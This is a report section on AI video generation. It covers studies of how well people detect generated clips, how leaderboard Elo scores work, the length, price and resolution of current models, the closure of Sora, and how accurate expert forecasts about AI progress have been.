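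DF26 provides a better comparison because each of its three open models made clips both from text and from a real frame. Starting from a real frame lowered the detection rate from 45% to 25% for LTX 2.3 and from 52% to 34% for Wan 2.2. For HunyuanVideo, the rates were 43% from text and 46% from an image, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A real starting frame seems to make clips harder to detect or make little difference. The 79% and the 25% both come from versions of LTX. The scenes differ, but the gap suggests how much a newer version can change the result.

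Sarfraz and colleagues provide good evidence that a video's subject affects how real it looks. Viewers recognized only about 48% of the real environmental clips as real, compared with 64% of real clips overall. The researchers also conclude that realism depends more on context than on the model, but their design cannot support that comparison.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine generators the same starting frames from real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies (*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*). Twenty reviewers judged about 16,000 generated clips, with three reviewers per clip, and could answer "uncertain". They correctly identified 60.3% of the generated clips and mistook 22.8% of the real ones for generated. The average detection rate was 68.6% for the four open models and 52.9% for the five closed ones. The lowest rates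 were 40.7% for Seedance 2.0 and 45.1% for Kling. All 20 reviewers found the closed models harder to detect.

In DF26, by contrast, viewers recognized the commercial clips more often than the open ones, and did best on Grok Imagine (77%) and Wan 2.6 (75%). This is possibly because the commercial models in DF26 had to generate the person and the room from text. A polished, well-lit clip may attract votes on a leaderboard but look suspicious next to ordinary webcam footage. When a clip starts from a real first frame, viewers lose that clue and can judge only the motion, which the stronger models may handle better. Nobody has tested this directly, and crisis scenes differ from speeches in many other ways.

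Some of the crisis clips were reliably convincing. All three reviewers called 1,080 of them real, compared with the roughly 625 (about 4% of all clips) expected if every clip had the same 33.9% chance of getting a "real" answer. Liang and colleagues then showed these 1,080 clips to two more reviewers each, and 633 (59%) got two more "real" answers, compared with the 11% expected if all clips were equally convincing. So even when the average detection rate is 60%, there can be hundreds of clips that nearly everyone would believe.

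Sharing makes generated video even harder to detect, at least for software. Liang and colleagues compressed the clips again, halved their width and height, cut the frame rate to 8 frames a second and added a fake news badge. Across five configurations of two detectors built on vision-language models, the average share of generated clips recognized fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

### What gives a video away

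*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the eye movements of 40 people watching five-second clips, to find out what viewers notice. The clips contained no identifiable people. Half were real, and Veo 3.1 generated the other half from a description and one frame of a real video. Each person saw only one version of a scene, either real or generated.

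Viewers asked to spot the generated clips were right 66.4% of the time. They did better on physics experiments from Physics-IQ (70.8%) than on professional stock footage of subjects such as wildlife, food and sports (62.0%). The physics scenes may have been easier because each one centres on an event with a definite outcome, so errors are harder to miss.

Of the 40 participants, 25 said they decided by looking for things that could not happen, such as an object that changed or a movement that broke the laws of physics. The other 15 relied on a general impression. One mentioned "artificial looking textures", and another thought "everything looks too perfect". The first group looked at more points in each clip and moved their eyes shorter distances between them, which fits a methodical search.

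Searching for faults only helps if the viewer looks in the right place. In one generated clip, an orange ball rolls quickly across the picture while a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown. Viewers who took the clip for real had spent more time looking away from the tennis ball, because the faster movement drew their attention.

Eye movements hardly differed between real and generated clips overall, but viewers looked at more points in a generated clip when they mistook it for real than when they recognized it as generated. This is probably because people stop searching once they find a fault.

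In a second study, from October 2026, Shi and colleagues had another 40 people watch each clip twice before answering. Accuracy rose to 78.4%. All of these clips showed physics experiments, so the fairer comparison is with the earlier 70.8%, and differences between the viewers and clips could explain part of the gain. A second viewing may help because people look at different parts of the scene. In one clip, where juice pours from a dispenser but the liquid level does not change, eye tracking showed that people mostly watched the stream the first time and looked more at the level the second time.

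The researchers then tested whether eye movements alone could predict how realistic a video looks. Fifty more people watched 300 clips from five other generators, including Sora 2, Gen-4.5 and Kling 3.0. They rated a clip's realism from 1 to 5 if they recognized it as generated, and a clip they took for real was scored as a 5. The researchers classed the 165 clips with an average score above 3 as realistic.

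A program that used only viewers' eye movements correctly sorted 71.3% of the clips into realistic and unrealistic. A program that used seven automatic quality scores from VBench sorted 60.0% correctly, or 61.4% when the two groups were weighted equally. Always answering "realistic" would have been right 55% of the time. This is further evidence that scores for qualities such as smoothness and consistency capture only a small part of what makes a video look real.

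The best clue was whether a viewer looked at the same places on both viewings, which people did more with clips they found unrealistic. Shi and colleagues suggest that generated scenes offer less to explore, so viewers return to the same few spots. The method needs several viewers, since its accuracy was only 56% with one viewer per clip and rose to about 72% with eight. Those eight viewers could simply say whether the clip looked real, so the method is mainly useful for showing developers where in the picture viewers found something to check.

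### Do viewers know how good they are?

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well people judge their own ability to tell generated video from real footage. Each of 973 US adults watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, such as cats playing or people cooking. Half were real and half came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, with almost equal accuracy on real and generated clips. The average $d'$ was 0.66.

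Before starting, participants predicted on average that they would get 61.9% right, which was very close to their actual score. But they underestimated how well other people would do, placing themselves 12.8 points too high when asked where they would rank among 100 American adults.

Large errors in both directions partly cancel out in the average. The weakest quarter of participants predicted they would get 59% right but got 45%, while the strongest quarter predicted 64% and got 82%. Xue and colleagues note that this resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least able people overrate themselves most.

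As in Runway's test, however, luck strongly affects scores on so few clips. If everyone had a true accuracy of 62.5%, scores on 18 clips would still have a standard deviation of about 11.4 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 13.7 points, so chance accounts for roughly 70% of the variance in scores. The lowest-scoring quarter's true accuracy was therefore probably about 57%, close to the 59% they predicted, and the highest-scoring quarter's was about 68%. Much of the apparent misjudgement may come from sorting people by a noisy score.

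Other results are less vulnerable to this problem because they don't depend on sorting people by score. Older participants did worse than younger ones but did not lower their expectations to match. People who used AI tools more often, or rated their own knowledge of AI more highly, did better but overestimated themselves more. Participants who were overconfident in their answers were also more willing to share clips they believed were real. That is only a correlation, and participants answered the sharing question immediately after judging whether the clip was real, which may have influenced their answers.

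### Short clips and forewarned viewers

The best of these results reach level 2, a convincing five-second clip. The clearest case is LTX 2.3 generating a person talking from a real starting frame. Gen-4.5 came close with a wider range of subjects. Not all recent models do this well. Viewers in DF26 identified three quarters of the clips from two commercial models as generated, although both models had been released only months before the test.

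Level 3 requires a clip to obey physics. People recognized most of Veo 3.1's physics scenes as generated, often because something impossible happened. Even if a clip fooled viewers, that would not establish level 3, because they can miss an error in a part of the picture they aren't watching, as the tennis ball example shows.

None of these experiments provides evidence about level 4 or 5. The longest clips with a stated length lasted 12 seconds, which leaves little time for a character to leave and return or for drift to build up. Longer clips could change the results considerably even for a good model, since viewers would have more chances to notice a fault. Most of the tests also removed the sound, which hides badly matched speech but also good sound that might have made a clip more convincing.

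All the detection scores come from people who knew that some of the clips were generated, which probably makes them better at finding fakes than people scrolling through a feed. There is some evidence for this in the first eye-tracking study, where participants began by watching 20 clips just to describe them. In one generated clip, a balloon bursts while a stick on a rotating platform turns into two. People who were only describing the scene looked mostly at the balloon, while people looking for fakes paid more attention to the stick.

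A warning also makes people doubt real footage. Viewers called 24% of the real clips in DF26 fake, and 42% of those in Runway's test. Even asking people afterwards whether a video was altered can bring out such doubts. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some people who had just watched the unaltered version of a video said yes when researchers asked whether it had been digitally altered.

Watching AI-generated videos can make people doubt the human-made videos they see afterwards. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) divided 100 people into two groups. One group first watched clearly labelled AI-generated videos, and the other watched human-made videos. Both groups then watched only human-made videos. The group that had started with AI videos reported more doubt that the later videos were authentic and less confidence in their own judgement.

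## What released systems can do

In December 2026, a customer could generate 45 seconds of video with sound from a single request, nearly four times the length of the longest clips in the viewer tests. Makers publish the length, resolution and price of their clips, but rarely how often a clip is good enough to use. Buyers mostly judge quality by rankings based on votes.

### How votes become a score

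A voter sees two results for the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counts only votes from evaluators it has vetted, according to Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. Arena, another ranking site, uses crowdsourced votes. Both convert the votes into Elo scores. If models A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the share of votes that A should win against B is

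$$P_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Pinggy's *Best Video Generation AI Models in 2026* (2026), a company's market guide, gives the Artificial Analysis scores for October. On the leaderboard for text-to-video with sound, Alibaba's Wan 3.0 led with 1,156, and Kling 3.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, had 1,000. With a 156-point lead, Wan should win about 71% of votes against Kling ($1/(1 + 10^{-156/400}) \approx 0.71$).

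Only the gap between two models' scores matters, so adding 500 points to every score would change no prediction. Artificial Analysis sets the scale by fixing one model at 1,000. Its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* used Seedance 1.5 pro in June and Kling 3.0 in October. Between those months, Google's Veo 3.1 went from one point ahead of Kling 3.0 to 35 behind, or from an even split to about 45% of votes. Its listed score fell further, from 1,094 to 965, mostly because the fixed model changed.

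Other scores are just as easy to misread. Runway (2025) called its Gen-4.5 model the world's best, with 1,247 points. That is more than Wan 3.0 has now, but it was measured on an older scale. By October, Gen-4.5 had dropped to 23rd on the leaderboard for silent video. CodeSOTA (2026) lists Veo 3.1 at 1,381, but that score comes from Arena, which has different voters and a different scale.

A shared reference model would not fully solve the problem, because the gaps between models also depend on what voters judge. In June, Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 tied at 1,211 on the board with sound. On the silent board, HappyHorse led by 84 points, which means it would be expected to win about 62% of votes between the two.

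With about 6,000 votes per model, the June scores had margins of error of roughly 9 points, so a 30-point gap between two models is probably real. It is also small, since voters prefer the higher-scoring model only 54% of the time. PonPon's *AI Video Benchmarks Explained* advises buyers to treat models within 30 to 50 points of each other as tied, which is sensible for choosing a product, but it mistakenly calls small gaps noise.

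### Still images

In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 led Arena's leaderboard for still images with 1,248 points, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, according to OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026). *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 joined the leaderboard in late November with 1,296 points, in only 11th place. If the scale did not shift in those nine months, GPT Image 1.5 would win about 43% of votes against Seedream 5.5.

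OpenAI has since replaced its February model. Curious Refuge's *OpenAI’s New AI Tools are huge for Filmmakers* found that GPT Image 2 costs more than Google's Nano Banana 2 but consistently did better at film stills and kept characters the same from shot to shot. OpenAI had released version 2.5 by October.

Resolution no longer separates the best image models. Qwen-Image-2.0 and HiDream-O1-Image, for example, both generate images of up to 2048 by 2048 pixels. Voters seem to care little about higher resolution. In February, the "2K" version of Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 1,237 and the ordinary version 1,233, a difference within the margin of error.

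### Video from a single request

Clips have become much longer. Moore, an investor, recalls in *There is no God Tier video model* (2025) that generating more than three or four seconds was a struggle in early 2024. By October 2025, Moore expected 10 to 15 seconds with sound from any good model. A year later, the usual range was 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). On 8 December 2026, Alibaba released HappyWan, which generates up to 45 seconds at once, a length the company calls the longest in the world (IT之家, *阿里巴巴推出AI视频生成模型HappyWan*, 2026).

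The table compares HappyWan with six other leading models, all of which also generate sound. HappyWan's prices come from 钛媒体's *阿里HappyWan45秒的胜利，和视频模型算不过来的账*, Kling 4.0's limits from 网易智能's *可灵AI发布Kling 4.0* (2026), and MAGI-2's details from Faisal's *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (2026). Omni Flash's price is the August figure in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, and the rest comes from Pinggy. The last column gives the October scores for text-to-video with sound.

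| Model | Longest single pass | Highest resolution | Price per second | Elo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HappyWan | 45 s | 1080p | 0.3–1.2 yuan | – |
| Kling 4.0 | 30 s | 1080p and 4K to follow | – | – |
| MAGI-2 | 30 s | 1080p | $0.08 | – |
| Wan 3.0 | 30 s | 1080p | $0.05–0.20 | 1,156 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 30 s | 1080p | varies by region | 1,143 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 10 s | 4K | about $0.10 | 1,113 |
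| Veo 3.1 | 8 s | 4K | $0.40–0.60 | 965 |

Customers currently have to choose between length and resolution. The models that can make videos of 30 seconds or more are limited to 1080p, and the two that offer 4K are limited to 10 seconds or less. A 4K frame has four times as many pixels as a 1080p frame, so 10 seconds of 4K contains about as many pixels as 40 seconds of 1080p at the same frame rate. Both kinds of model may therefore use a similar amount of computation per video.

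As with still images, voters give little credit for higher resolution. On the August image-to-video leaderboard, Kling 3.0 scored 1,072 at 1080p and 1,066 at 720p. With that gap, the 1080p version should win only about 51% of votes between the two, and it cost 29% more.

MAGI-2 came out on 24 November 2026. It has 480 billion parameters, about four times as many as August's MAGI-2 Preview, and uses about 28 billion of them for each token. Within a day it tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's image-to-video board with 1,163 points. Across four kinds of task it averaged 1,150.3, compared with 998.5 for the Preview, so voters should prefer the full model about 71% of the time. A 30-second clip costs $2.40, compared with $6.00 from Wan 3.0 at 1080p. Faisal notes that at least one reviewer found MAGI-2 less reliable than its rivals on precise camera moves and sound, and that one test clip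 included an unrequested character.

In a "single pass", the customer makes one request, but the system may run more than one computation, as the Preview does with its two stages. The resulting video can also contain several shots, as HappyWan can cut between camera angles and places within its 45 seconds.

爱范儿's *实测阿里 HappyWan，我终于体会到了 AI 拍大片的快乐* (2026) describes a reviewer's two demanding tests. In one, a swordsman knocks a teacup into the air, two men fight for more than twenty seconds, and then one of them catches the same cup. In the other, a dancer moves through five locations with the same face and clothes. These are better signs of memory than anything in a five-second clip, because the model had to reproduce an object and a person after a change of scene. However, two successes are too few to estimate a success rate, and 45 seconds is short of the minutes that level 4 requires.

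### Longer videos are still joined together

In October 2026, the video platform Higgsfield raised its limit on video length from one minute to ten. Higgsfield's *AI Long Video Generator* states that one generation lasts up to 30 seconds and that the tool does not render a several-minute video from one script in one pass. A ten-minute video therefore needs at least 20 generated scenes. gen-ai.news' *Higgsfield takes AI video from 1 minute to over 10* (2026) described the change as "longer native generation", with OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra providing the "video backbone", which is wrong, or at least misleading.

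GPT-6 Astra runs the production. According to IT之家's *AI长视频时代来临* (2026), it calls outside tools for jobs such as 3D modelling, which helps keep characters and places consistent. MindStudio describes how the model made a different video with a talking presenter. It split the narration into segments, sent each one to a commercial avatar program, assembled the results, then transcribed the finished audio to check for clipped words. The job took about 50 minutes and would have cost roughly $60.

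Other long formats work similarly. Magic Hour (2026) sells 60-second videos that it assembles from short generations by Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. Seedance 2.5 can extend a clip in several rounds, and Kuaishou plans to let Kling 4.0 users extend clips to two minutes.

Joining scenes that all start from the same reference pictures of a character has two advantages over a long rollout. The face does not drift from scene to scene, and an editor can replace one bad scene without touching the others. But the pictures help only with what they show, such as an actor's face and coat. A chair that none of them shows may change position at every cut.

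### Video that responds as it plays

Some systems generate video while the viewer watches. Google opened Genie 4 to developers in November 2026. It produces 720p scenes with sound, and a user can move through and control them in real time, according to gen-ai.news' *Google Opens Genie 4 World Model to Developers via Gemini API* (2026). Orbis, which the young company Visko launched in September, streams 4K video and accepts new prompts without stopping, according to gen-ai.news' *Visko launches Orbis, a new real-time AI video model* (2026).

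Speed is the obvious difficulty in generating video in real time. At 24 frames a second, a system has to finish a frame every 42 milliseconds on average. Wan's small 2025 model takes over five minutes to generate a five-second clip, so it would have to run about 60 times faster, even at 720p.

Live generation is also a harder test of quality than an ordinary clip, because nobody can discard a bad take before the viewer sees it. In Genie 4, the user decides where to look and can turn back to check whether an object, such as a door, is still there. When Orbis launched, nobody outside Visko had assessed its picture quality at 4K.

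### What votes on short clips miss

Voters choose whichever clip they find more attractive at first sight or hearing, for whatever reason. Moore argued in 2025 that video models had become so realistic that further rankings would mostly reflect taste. Some evidence supports this. Viewers misjudged more than four in ten clips in Runway's own test of Gen-4.5. Voters on the silent board now prefer 22 other entries to it, but that doesn't establish that all 22 look more real.

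Moore also suspected that progress was slowing, but the following year's results count against this. Veo 3.1 was new when Moore wrote. By October 2026, Wan 3.0's lead over it was large enough to predict that Wan would win 75% of votes between the two. That margin is too large to attribute to a passing fashion in colour or lighting.

Voters can also like a clip that is wrong. The Markup's *How We Tested AI Generated Dance Videos* (January 2026) reported a test of four commercial models with prompts for traditional and popular dances. The dancers looked lifelike, but none performed the dance in the prompt. A voter who doesn't know the dance would probably choose the most graceful dancer anyway. The subject's appearance also changed between frames in about a third of the videos, a clear improvement on tests from late 2024.

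The major rankings also disagree. Wan 3.0 led the Artificial Analysis board in October but was eighth on Arena's video board in mid-November, behind Seedance 2.0 and 2.5, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Earlier, xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0 entered one text-to-video board in first place and another in fourth, as *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports. Some of this disagreement is due to chance, since the margins of error on Arena's March board (2026) were wide enough that the leading model could have ranked anywhere from first to sixth.

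Scoring rules also affect rankings. The Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE ranked MiniMax H3 first in October with 71.46 points, ahead of Wan 3.0 (66.63) and Seedance 2.5 (64.63). But it gave zero for any task that a model refused or could not finish within its length limit, and 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) notes that Seedance lost points this way because it restricts videos of real people. Those refusals matter to a buyer who needs such videos, but they don't measure picture quality.

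### Films, advertisements and retakes

In October 2025, Moore reported that OpenAI was producing an animated feature for $30 million, with 30 people working for nine months. If the film lasts 90 minutes, the budget comes to about $333,000 a minute. The most expensive version of OpenAI's video model, Sora 2 Pro, cost $30 a minute in June 2026. Generating the whole film 100 times at that price would cost $270,000, less than 1% of the budget. Nearly all the money must therefore go to other work, such as writing, design, voices, editing and choosing which version to keep.

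Advertising suits the current models better because the videos are short and companies want many of them. OpenAI's *Higgsfield AI ships new video features in a day with GPT-6 Astra* describes a customer who asks for 100 variations of a successful advertisement. OpenAI's earlier *How Higgsfield turns simple ideas into cinematic social videos* (2026) describes clips for TikTok and similar sites made from a product link or an image. Higgsfield also makes tutorials of more than ten minutes for its own YouTube channel. It says that GPT-6 Astra has removed much of the manual work, though it still employs about 200 creative staff.

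Creators' complaints give a better idea of quality than showreels do. The HappyWan reviewer says that users of earlier models would usually get a good five-second clip after several tries, extend it, and find that the main character had a different face. If a prop is wrong for two seconds, they have to remake the whole video. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a November comparison of Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 and Wan 3.0, lists similar faults, including noodles that twist unnaturally around chopsticks and shop signs with garbled characters. The testers spent 100 yuan on just a few videos, and argue that price comparisons should include failed attempts.

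Failed attempts can make long clips expensive. Suppose that a five-second stretch is usable 80% of the time, and that failures are independent. To get 30 usable seconds from separate five-second clips, a creator has to generate 30/0.8 = 37.5 seconds on average. A single 30-second clip is usable throughout only $0.8^6$ = 26% of the time, so the creator has to generate about 114 seconds on average. At MAGI-2's price, the single clip would cost $9.16, compared with $3.00 for the separate clips. The long clip may still be worth the extra cost because it avoids joins where a face could change. Alibaba lets HappyWan users correct one moment of a finished video without changing the rest, which would remove most of the extra cost if it works reliably.

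Even so, generation is now cheap compared with labour. The hobbyist who made a feature-length film discarded about seven seconds for every second kept. At that rate and $0.08 a second, generating a two-hour film would cost about $4,600. This excludes the time spent watching 16 hours of footage to find the two that are usable.

Kuaishou reports that Kling has more than 100 million users, over 50,000 business customers and annual revenue of about $500 million. Such wide adoption is weak evidence of realism, because many uses of short clips, such as jokes, product shots and animation, do not require anyone to mistake the video for real footage.

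### The closure of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, which had been the best-known video generator. The app shut down on 26 April, and developers lost access on 24 September.

OpenAI reportedly cut Sora because of its cost. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* places it among the "side projects" that OpenAI cut because they used so many servers. OpenAI moved the resources to business software and coding tools and ended a planned deal with Disney worth about $1 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*. Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?*, an investor's analysis, cites reports that Sora used $15 million of computing a day and earned $1.4 million from in-app purchases over its lifetime. Those earnings would have paid for a little over two hours of computing at that rate.

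Poor quality does not seem to explain the decision. Sora 2 was still on the June board, 131 points behind the leading models, a gap that implies they would win about 68% of votes against it. But it was only 14 points behind Veo 3.1, which Google kept selling at four times the price. Activant estimates that a ten-second clip from a leading model costs roughly $1.30 in computing, while OpenAI charged developers $1.00 for ten seconds of Sora 2. If the estimate is right for Sora, OpenAI was losing money even on paying customers.

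Price is a poor guide to a model's quality, and perhaps to what it costs to run. On the August board, Veo 3.1 cost $24.00 a minute and ranked tenth, while the three leading models cost between $6.00 and $9.07. Some of the newest models may be cheaper to run, as MAGI-2's design suggests. Others may be sold below cost, with investors or a parent company covering the loss. In November, Kling raised nearly 20 billion yuan and Google cut the price of Omni Flash by 30%.

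Sora may return as a professional tool. In October, OpenAI was negotiating with a new company whose founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, the former head of Sora research. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) reports that the company would adapt the model for filmmakers and that OpenAI would receive shares in return. The two sides had not decided whether the company would get the model's weights.

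## Expert surveys and dated predictions

In four surveys between 2016 and 2023, AI researchers predicted when machines would be able to do particular tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. None of the surveys included making a realistic video from a written description. The closest task, which appeared in three of the four, was producing video of a previously filmed scene from a new angle without returning to it.

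### A different walk through the house

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey. In May and June 2016, about a fifth of the researchers invited responded, 352 in all, and they had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Each saw a random selection from 32 tasks. One task requires an AI to watch a short clip and build a 3D model of the scene accurate enough to produce a "realistic video of the same scene from a substantially different angle". The survey's example is using a film of one walk through a house to make a film of a walk along a very different path.

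Respondents had to say when the task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A task could therefore count as feasible before anyone had done it.

Forty-two people answered the question about the new-angle video. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 11.6 years, or around the start of 2028. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that scored the survey in February 2023, reports that those who were asked for a number of years gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance (2021), 10 years for a 50% chance (2026) and 20 years for a 90% chance (2036).

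| Survey | People | Answers on this task | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 42 | 2026 (middle answer) or 2028 (combined forecast) |
| 2019 | 296 | not asked | – |
| 2022 | about 740 | – | 2027 (middle answer) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | about 250 | 2033 or earlier (combined forecast) |

The 2022 date comes from Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, which grades the first two of Grace's surveys. For 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists six tasks that researchers expected to take more than ten years, and the new-angle video is not one of them. The typical estimate of when that task would have a 50% chance of being feasible was about 1.9 years sooner than in 2022, but the confidence interval runs from about two months to more than three and a half years. Of the 32 tasks included in both years, forecasts for seven moved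 closer by a statistically significant amount, while chance alone would produce one or two significant changes. Researchers' expectations clearly shifted that year, but the size of the shift for any one task is uncertain.

### Has anyone done it?

The answer depends on how much the new camera path differs from the original. If the new path mostly shows surfaces that were visible in the first film, the task is reconstruction, which software could do well by the early 2020s. Neural radiance fields, a method from 2020, train a small network on pictures of a single scene to predict the colour and density of every point in it. The program then calculates what a camera would record from a new position.

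Reconstruction cannot help if the new path leads into a room that the first film never showed. The model has to invent the room and keep it the same, which is harder and is the problem that video generators face. Genie 4 now lets a user walk through generated scenes in real time, but the models in the MemoBench tests often lost objects when the camera turned away.

Graders of the forecasts were inconsistent about this task. Alexander's first table gives 2021 as the year AI achieved it, but two later tables in the same essay mark it as not yet achieved. Rethink Priorities counted it as achieved by February 2023, but its table shortens the task to "Generate video from a photograph", which is not what the survey asked.

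The easier version was probably feasible between 2021 and 2023, three to seven years before the dates from the 2016 survey. The version with unseen rooms is probably feasible now, since the question requires only a realistic video and a leading laboratory would have a year to make it. If so, the 2016 forecast was about right. None of the viewer tests described earlier used videos of this kind, so this has not been tested.

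This task is closest to level 2 of the five levels of claim, a convincing short clip, with a little of level 4 because the house has to stay the same. But it also resembles a face swap, because a camera has already recorded the furniture, the light and the layout. So even if researchers were too cautious about the new-angle video, they might not have been too cautious about fully synthetic video.

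### From 42 answers to one year

A survey cannot simply average the years that people give, because one person who answers "never" would make the average infinite. Grace and colleagues instead turn each person's answers into a curve. Every respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance after 5 years, 50% after 10 and 90% after 20. The researchers fit a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to these points, which gives person $i$'s probability that the task will be feasible within $t$ years. The curve comes from the gamma family, which has one parameter for its shape and another for its scale in years. They then average the height of all $n$ curves at each year:

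$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The published year is the one in which this average reaches 50%.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), the report on the 2019 survey, instead draws a single curve from the median of all respondents' shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters.

Suppose that three people put the even chance at 5, 10 and 40 years, and that each curve has the simplest gamma shape, in which the chance that the task remains undone halves over each such period. The average curve reaches 50% when

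$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(2^{-t/5} + 2^{-t/10} + 2^{-t/40}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which happens at about 11.1 years. The table also shows what happens if the most sceptical person says 400 years instead of 40.

| Method | With 40 years | With 400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three answers | 18.3 | 138.3 |
| Average of the three curves (Grace) | 11.1 | 14.0 |
| Curve from median parameters (Zhang) | 10.0 | 10.0 |

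Averaging the curves limits the influence of an extreme answer but does not remove it. A few sceptics who gave distant dates would explain why the combined forecast for the new-angle video was 11.6 years when the middle answer was 10. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a gamma curve also assumes that the task will eventually be achieved, so the method cannot represent the view that it never will be.

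### How the wording moves the year

The surveys use two versions of the question about timing. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimate the chance that the task will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two versions often produce different forecasts, although they should produce the same one. In 2016, respondents who gave years expected a 50% chance that AI could write a top-forty song within 10 years, while those who gave probabilities put that chance at 27.5%.

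Asking people for years rather than probabilities can change their forecasts greatly. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who gave years forecast a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities forecast it within 34. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the researchers give them equal weight.

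Forecasts change even more when the same future is described in different words. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every *task* by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every *occupation* by 2116. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered several specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had already found that asking about specific jobs first led to much later dates.

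Forecasts for the new-angle video task seem to depend less on the version of the question than forecasts for most tasks. When Rethink Priorities compared the two versions of ten questions from 2016, the video question was one of three for which the answers agreed at the ten-year mark. But only 42 people were divided between the two versions, so the agreement could be luck.

### The nearest task of 2019

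The 2019 survey contained no task about generating images or video. The closest task to photorealism was for a program to read a text aloud so well that an expert listener could not tell the recording from a voice actor's. Zhang and colleagues also made the wording stricter by requiring that a laboratory had achieved a task and made it public, whereas the 2016 survey required only that a laboratory could achieve it.

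The 2019 forecasts were earlier than the 2016 ones, even though the 2019 question was stricter and should have produced later dates. The median forecast for a 50% chance was 10 years among 24 people in 2016 and 3 years among 20 people in 2019, which moved the date from 2026 to 2022. The middle half of the 2019 answers ranged from 2 to 10 years. Part of the change may be due to who answered, because six people who took part in 2016 gave a median of 7 years when asked again in 2019.

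In February 2023, Rethink Priorities judged that no public system had yet met the 2016 version of this task. By that judgement, the new respondents in 2019 were slightly too optimistic about artificial speech, while the other respondents' dates for the new-angle video look too cautious. The speech task sets a higher standard because an expert must be unable to tell artificial speech from real speech, whereas the video only has to be "realistic".

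### How good were the forecasts as a whole?

The tasks outside this subject give some idea of how much to trust such surveys. Rethink Priorities calculated a Brier score for all 32 tasks of 2016, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, where $o_i$ is 1 if the task was done and 0 if not:

$$B = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

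Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it to take two thirds as long, so their dates were not badly skewed toward too early or too late.

However, a single debatable decision can change the score considerably. For the new-angle video, Rethink Priorities rounded the forecast down to 10% and counted the task as done, which gives a squared error of 0.81. Counting it as undone would have cut the error to 0.01 and lowered the overall score by 0.025, to about 0.185. The researchers' whole advantage over always forecasting 50% is 0.04.

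Such decisions are common. Zhang and colleagues count outplaying professional testers at all Atari games as achieved in 2020, while Rethink Priorities and Alexander both list it as unmet in 2023.

Alexander found that the 2016 researchers had predicted six tasks too early and six too late. By his account, the 2022 survey was much less accurate. Nine tasks had been completed, all sooner than expected, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being completed by then. They expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although Alexander dates that achievement to 2019. If Alexander is right that the new-angle video task was completed in 2021, the researchers made the same mistake there, since in 2022 they still thought it was five years away.

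The count of nine early and none late is weaker evidence of excessive caution than it seems. Alexander graded the 2022 forecasts in 2023, and the earliest date in them was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late. The low probabilities given to eight of the nine are better evidence, though ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine.

Alexander suggests that people who have no real model of the future pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, whenever they are asked. In that case, a task predicted to be 10 years away in 2016 would still have been predicted to be 10 years away in 2022, making the predicted date six years later. The typical date moved by three years, about half as much. The date for the new-angle video moved by only one year, from 2026 to 2027, so the two groups roughly agreed on at least this task.

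### Four faces in a row

Another way to forecast is to extend a trend. In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the threats AI might pose over the following five years. To show how quickly image generation was improving, they printed four generated faces side by side, one for each year from 2014 to 2017. The 2014 face, by Goodfellow and colleagues, is small, grey and smudged, while the 2017 face, by Karras and colleagues, could pass at a glance for a photograph of a celebrity.

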